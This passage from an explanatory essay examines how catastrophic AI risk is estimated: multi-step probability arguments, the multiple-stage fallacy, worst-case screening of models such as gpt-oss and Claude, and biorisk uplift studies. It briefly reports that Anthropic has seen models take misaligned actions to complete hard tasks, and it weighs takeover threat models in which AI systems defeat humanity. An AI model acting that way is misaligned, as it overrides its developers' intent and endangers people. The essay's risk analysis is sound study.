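Their argument about incentives is less convincing. The same scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so they say an uncertain forecaster should report the high end of the plausible range. But they also say in a footnote that the rule rewards reporting the mean, which is the expected value and so does not exaggerate the risk. They set aside possible reasons for underestimation because, in their view, those who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof. That might be a sensible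 rule for policy, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, draws a milder conclusion from the lack of evidence, arguing that expert judgment may be the best guide available but that analysts can ask experts for things other than a probability.

Selection can inflate an estimate even when nobody is biased. If someone makes rough estimates of many quantities and picks the highest, that estimate is likely to be too high. This is called the optimizer's curse. If ten threats each carry a true risk of 1%, and an analyst is equally likely to put each one at 0.3% or 3%, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is put at 3%, so the top threat will almost always look three times as dangerous as it is. The effect is smaller when the true risks differ a lot. Carlsmith estimated a single risk and did not rank several. But if someone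 worries about AI because it topped a list of threats, the figure on that list is likely to be too high. How much too high depends on the size of the errors, which is unknown.

### Which average?

Bates reached a much lower estimate in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, asking for probabilities for steps much like Carlsmith's, then picked one answer at random for each step, multiplied them, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and the headline estimate was 1.6%. Bates argued that people overestimate the risk because they overlook how one low probability makes the whole product low, even when the others are high.

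This is the ceiling effect again, and Bates is right that it skews the results towards low risks. But it does not make the usual multiplication wrong, because the averages of independent quantities can be multiplied however skewed the results are, as in Nichols and Zeckhauser's 32-fold example.

The 1.6% is low mainly because Bates averaged the simulation results using the geometric mean of the odds. This means converting each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying all n odds together, taking the nth root and converting the result back to a probability. The ordinary mean of the same simulations was about 9.6%.

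To see why the choice of mean matters, suppose that the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%. Among 2,000 worlds split evenly between the two, 1 of the first thousand and 300 of the second would end in catastrophe. That is 15% overall, which is the ordinary mean, while the geometric mean is only 1.7%, or 2.0% when calculated from the odds. Forecasters sometimes have good reason to use geometric means when they pool several people's opinions. Bates, however, presented the results as worlds we might be living in, and the chance of catastrophe across possible worlds is the ordinary mean. The 1.6% therefore leaves out most of the expected risk rather than correcting for excess caution.

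Mixing different respondents' answers at random also lowered the result. In reply to a reader, Bates multiplied each person's own answers together and got an arithmetic mean of about 17.3%, compared with 9.6% after mixing. People who were pessimistic about one step tended to be pessimistic about others, and the random draws removed that correlation. Bates acknowledged that the method could fail if the steps were correlated.

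### The multiple-stage fallacy

Others think that multi-step estimates come out too low. In 2016 Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

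Yudkowsky blamed three errors. Forecasters do not update enough on the earlier stages having happened when they estimate later ones, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by adding stages. Carlsmith's list of possible biases largely repeats these errors.

The first error can be very large. Suppose that the world is equally likely to be badly or well prepared for AI. If it is badly prepared, each of two premises has a 0.9 chance of being true, and if it is well prepared, each has a 0.1 chance. Taken alone, each premise has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying these gives 25%. But the real chance that both are true is

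(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.41.

If the first premise comes true, the world is probably badly prepared, so the second premise should be given a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.5. With six premises of this kind, the correct probability that all come true is 27%, while multiplying six probabilities of 0.5 gives 1.6%.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, treats this as the main source of error. It compares the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers for each pair of premises and finds positive correlations in 13 of the 15 pairs. This shows that some reviewers were generally more pessimistic than others, but not that any of them failed to update on the earlier premises. The most pessimistic of the ten raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern, and put the overall risk at 65% even though their answers multiply to 44%.

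Yudkowsky's other target was Kaufman's estimate of the probability that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that the estimate already used conditional probabilities and that no other route to revival seemed likely enough to matter. Kaufman agreed that updating on imagined events is hard, but thought that breaking a question into stages usually helps. Kaufman gave the example of businesses, which routinely estimate how many potential customers will complete each step towards a purchase and do better than if they guessed the total. Kaufman also argued that two supposed failures were too few to condemn the method.

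In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021), also of MIRI, applied the charge to AI. He assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises of the three-premise version and got 77%. He thought even this was a little low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. He also thought Carlsmith had the argument backwards, because several things must go right for humanity to survive.

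Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions for survival, instead of those for catastrophe, creates the opposite problem. If survival depends on five things that each have an 80% chance, the risk of catastrophe is 67%, and every further requirement raises it. Listing separate routes to catastrophe can mislead in the same way. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a total risk of 40%, but if the true figure for each is 2%, the total is 18%. The errors in such a list do not compound, since the estimate for each route is 2.5 times too high and the total is 2.2 times too high.

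Carlsmith answered that using very few premises can hide how many things an outcome depends on, and that some outcomes really do depend on many. He and Soares both used the same three premises, so the number of premises cannot explain why Soares's figure is so much higher. They disagreed about how AI would develop. Soares expected that a system could become able to kill everyone quite suddenly, since a nearly workable design for a dangerous machine does little harm. Carlsmith replied that technologies usually start out bad and improve, as aeroplanes did after first flying only a few hundred feet.

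### A dispute over 2.6%

The argument resumed after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and estimated the risk in five stages. The estimates were a 90% chance that people would build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training would fail to make them safe, a 30% chance that better methods would fail too, a 40% chance that nobody would shut the systems down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that the systems could then defeat humanity. Multiplied together, these give a 2.6% risk, which the blogger called "totally fucking insane" to accept.

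Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and claimed to have avoided it by assuming at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that stating this assumption is not the same as updating on it. Harms also listed routes to catastrophe that the five stages left out, such as a gradual loss of human influence or a single rogue system among many safe ones. Harms mocked the practice of giving each step a reasonable-sounding figure by observing that a 99% chance of surviving each year implies a 63% chance of doom within a century. A reader of the LessWrong version of Harms's reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, defended the 2.6% estimate as fairly close to the 5% median in a large survey of AI experts.

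Harms's complaint about updating is strongest for the second and third stages. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than it looked, yet Bentham's Bulldog gave the better methods the same 70% chance of success as ordinary training. Cutting that to 40% doubles the total risk to 5.2%. But even if the better methods and the shutdown were both certain to fail, the total would be only 22%, because the estimate still includes a 70% chance that ordinary training is enough. Bentham's Bulldog based that figure on the friendliness of existing models. Harms thinks they look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do serious harm.

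## 2025 and 2026: worst-case assumptions in assessments of AI models

AI companies' safety policies mostly set limits on what a model can do, not on the probability of a catastrophe. Before a release, a company tests whether the model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. If the tests are inconclusive, the company may assume the model could help until it can rule that out. This kind of assessment relies on worst-case assumptions, as EPA's cancer estimates did, but often for a different purpose.

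### Screening and estimating

Suppose a regulator accepts risks of up to 1 in 10,000. If an analyst makes every assumption as unfavourable to a product as possible and still gets only 1 in 50,000, the product passes. Compounded conservatism does no harm in this case, because the true risk can only be lower and nobody needs a better estimate. If the analyst gets 1 in 500 instead, the product fails, but its true risk could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The failure is a reason to investigate further or add protection. Nichols and Zeckhauser's objection applies if someone reports 1 in 500 as the size of the risk or uses it to rank the product against others.

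The Safety Case Forum, a group of British nuclear operators, advised engineers in *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015) to be conservative when checking that a plant can withstand foreseeable faults, but normally to use best estimates when calculating accident probabilities. Even in the fault checks, only the overall result has to be conservative. The forum warned that combining too many cautious inputs can make a plant less safe, for example by requiring extra inspections that expose maintenance workers to radiation.

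### A model that passed

OpenAI ran a worst-case screen of gpt-oss before releasing it in 2025. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download and modify it. Users can retrain such a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, so testing only the released version would miss much of the danger. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. To simulate that attacker, they trained the model to comply with harmful requests, then used OpenAI's best methods to improve its abilities in biology and cybersecurity.

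The altered model performed worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already rated below "High", the level at which a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group agreed that gpt-oss had not reached that level either, and OpenAI released it.

A high score would have been harder to interpret because, as Wallace and colleagues wrote, a model that does well on their cybersecurity tests may still be below "High", whereas one that does badly probably lacks skills an attacker would need. The pass also depends on whether the worst case tested was bad enough, since people can keep a downloaded model for years and retrain it with methods that did not exist in 2025.

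The team also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models to see how much danger the release would add. They gave only gpt-oss the special training, and acknowledged that this understated what the others could do. The comparison therefore had the same flaw as comparing EPA's inflated estimate for benzene with its restrained one for lead. In this case, the flaw strengthens the conclusion that the release added little danger, because gpt-oss only slightly outperformed the other models even with the special training. A fair comparison would probably show that the release added even less.

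### A model that nobody could clear

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities, or when the company has not established that the model is far enough below them. As a precaution, it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic stated that it did not yet know whether the model needed these protections and that it might remove them if further tests showed that it did not.

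Clearing a model has since become harder. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted the company as saying that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Axios also reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its upcoming model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Once models get top marks on a test, a company that relied on it would have to treat every new model as dangerous, however small the actual danger.

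Anthropic began publishing broader risk reports in February 2026. In the first, it argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion. The conclusion could still be correct despite the inadequate argument.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its judgments include "unlikely" and "expected harm is low", which are estimates rather than worst cases. But Anthropic raised its overall rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". According to a news report carried by the trading platform Webull, the company thought its arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose the more conservative rating because of uncertainty.

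New evidence could justify a higher rating, and Anthropic had seen models take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. Greater uncertainty can also raise the expected value. But if Anthropic had already allowed for both, a further increase for safety's sake would make the rating less informative. Readers could not tell how much of the change since February reflected greater danger and how much greater caution. The company could have kept its best estimate and stated its uncertainty separately.

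### What capability tests leave out

A person who wants to use a biological weapon must learn how to make it, obtain materials and a laboratory, produce it and release it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) argued that researchers had concentrated on access to information, which is only an early step, and should study the whole chain. The paper also found little evidence that language models of the time helped even with that step. One study reported that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but it did not check what people could find on the internet without them. Two studies that made this comparison, with 45 and 100 participants, found no statistically significant benefit from using a model. Studies this small can miss a real effect, and the models they tested are now long out of date.

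In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the tests used by eight AI companies. Many were sets of questions on which models already outscored human experts. They thought a low score was reassuring but a high one "highly ambiguous", because answering questions leaves out the physical work. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adopting ASL-3, since the tests could not rule out the danger. They criticized the tests as poor estimates of risk, which is compatible with using them as a screen.

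Ho and Berg found no published biorisk evaluations from four of the eight companies. A ranking based on published warnings would therefore make the companies that test most look the most dangerous, just as EPA's method made a chemical look worse the more species scientists had tested it on.

Two experiments from 2026 show how much the result depends on which step researchers measure. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores.

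*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, run between June and August 2025. Access to language models did not substantially increase how many completed complex procedures, although it was associated with a modest benefit. Anyone who had assumed that a fourfold gain on a computer would carry over to the laboratory would have overestimated the danger.

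The trial cannot settle the question for late 2026, because models have improved greatly since. The broadcaster WDBO reported that in September 2026 Anthropic said its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that for current models the evidence "is no longer certain". Ho and Berg had also warned that laboratory trials can mislead in either direction, because the trials may provide equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, but may also allow less time than a determined attacker would take.

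When AI makes one step of an attack more likely to succeed, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises in the same proportion, however hard the other steps are. If an attack requires four steps, each with a 10% chance of success, it succeeds 1 time in 10,000. If AI raises one step to 40%, the attack succeeds 4 times in 10,000. The other steps do keep the absolute risk small, and a company that measures only the fourfold increase cannot tell whether AI has multiplied a large risk or a tiny one.

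### Estimating the whole chain

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated every step of one scenario, in which an individual or very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. Righetti multiplied the number of people with relevant training by the shares who could do the laboratory work, would try, and would avoid being stopped, and then by the chance that an attack would spread and the number of deaths if it did. Righetti works at the research institute GovAI and was also a co-author of the laboratory trial.

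The table compares the baseline with a hypothetical future in which AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work and helps attackers plan. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the estimates and gave their own. The brackets show 90% ranges.

| Estimate | Baseline | With the hypothetical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti: annual chance of such an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
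| Reviewers' median | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Righetti: deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers' median | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

These are central estimates, not upper bounds, and they may be too low by Nichols and Zeckhauser's standard because Righetti's death tolls are medians of a simulated distribution rather than means. A lognormal distribution with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 has an s of about 1.7, so its mean is about four times its median. On that basis, the expected toll with the hypothetical AI would be nearly 60,000 deaths a year, compared with the median of 14,000. Reporting the top of the range, 305,000, would overstate the expected toll about fivefold.

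The higher figures also depend on AI reaching the specified level. Righetti defined the laboratory part of that level as a result in a randomised trial. The trial by Hong and colleagues gave no sign that mid-2025 models had reached it, though its participants were novices, not specifically science graduates.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposed a general method, developed mainly for cyberattacks. For each step, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the answers, so high values count only in proportion to their probability, as Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted.

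To avoid counting an obstacle twice, Murray and colleagues leave out steps that could fail for the same reasons as earlier ones. They acknowledge that dividing an estimate into very fine steps can exclude routes that an expert would have considered when judging the whole. To test their review process, they secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, in a field with far more data than bioterrorism.

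Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, prefer broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, to precise probabilities, which would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. But bands can reintroduce compounded conservatism. An assessor who multiplies three quantities, using the top of each tenfold band instead of its logarithmic midpoint, gets a result about 32 times higher.

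### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Physicists faced a similar problem with the RHIC particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared that its collisions could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Two groups of physicists calculated upper bounds on this risk, one from the survival of the Moon and the other from observations of exploding stars. The second group's main bound was 1 in 50 million over the collider's ten-year life, a level the group described as safe.

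Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that a bound is not an estimate, and that the observations were consistent with no risk at all. But anyone who relies on a bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing six billion people is an expected 120 deaths, and Kent thought nobody would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The bound was therefore too high to justify running the collider without other evidence, though this did not show that the collider was dangerous. Physicists also had theoretical reasons to think it safe, which Kent did not assess.

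A calculated risk may also rest on a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the argument for safety is sound. A safety study gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose that a study puts the risk at 1 in a billion, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and that the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is. Then

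P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The risk is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the study's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 biomedical papers if they all faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

Doubt about an argument could in principle lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but Ord and colleagues argued that when the estimate is almost zero, nearly any alternative is higher. Correcting for possible error matters much less for larger estimates. A 1 in 1,000 chance of error could move an estimate like Carlsmith's 5% by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

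The corrected figure is an expected value if both new probabilities are best guesses. If the analyst cautiously sets each at 1 in 100, the figure rises to 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher, and this is a new case of compounded conservatism. A better response is to look for a second, independent argument for safety. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the risk from flawed arguments falls from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion.

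The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not cover the platforms on which contractors rated the company's models. About 50,000 people had access. Any safety argument from that period that assumed the filters covered all traffic was wrong on that point, though the gap is not evidence that anyone misused the models.

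### Paying for caution

A company can act cautiously without inflating its estimate of the risk. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of harm. The expected loss is $2 billion, so safeguards that would prevent all of the harm are worth buying if they cost less than that, even though the model is probably harmless. If the company raised the probability to 60% to be safe, it would be willing to pay up to $6 billion for the same safeguards, three times what they are worth.

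Kent argued that society should also be averse to risk and give catastrophes extra weight. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubted this, but such an adjustment would change the value of the loss, not its probability.

Safeguards can also harm other people. Anthropic acknowledged that its filters use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a larger objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that policies meant to keep powerful AI in few hands reduce competition and leave many products dependent on the same models, so that a single flaw can affect all of them. They would rather strengthen society's defences against misuse. If a restriction would prevent the whole $10 billion loss but cause $1.5 billion of expected harm in these ways, it would be worth spending at most another $500 million on it.

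This objection has less force against Anthropic's filters, because the model stays on sale and the company can remove the filters if later tests show they are unnecessary. It applies more directly to restrictions on open-weight models, but underestimating the risk of those models is also harder to correct, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.
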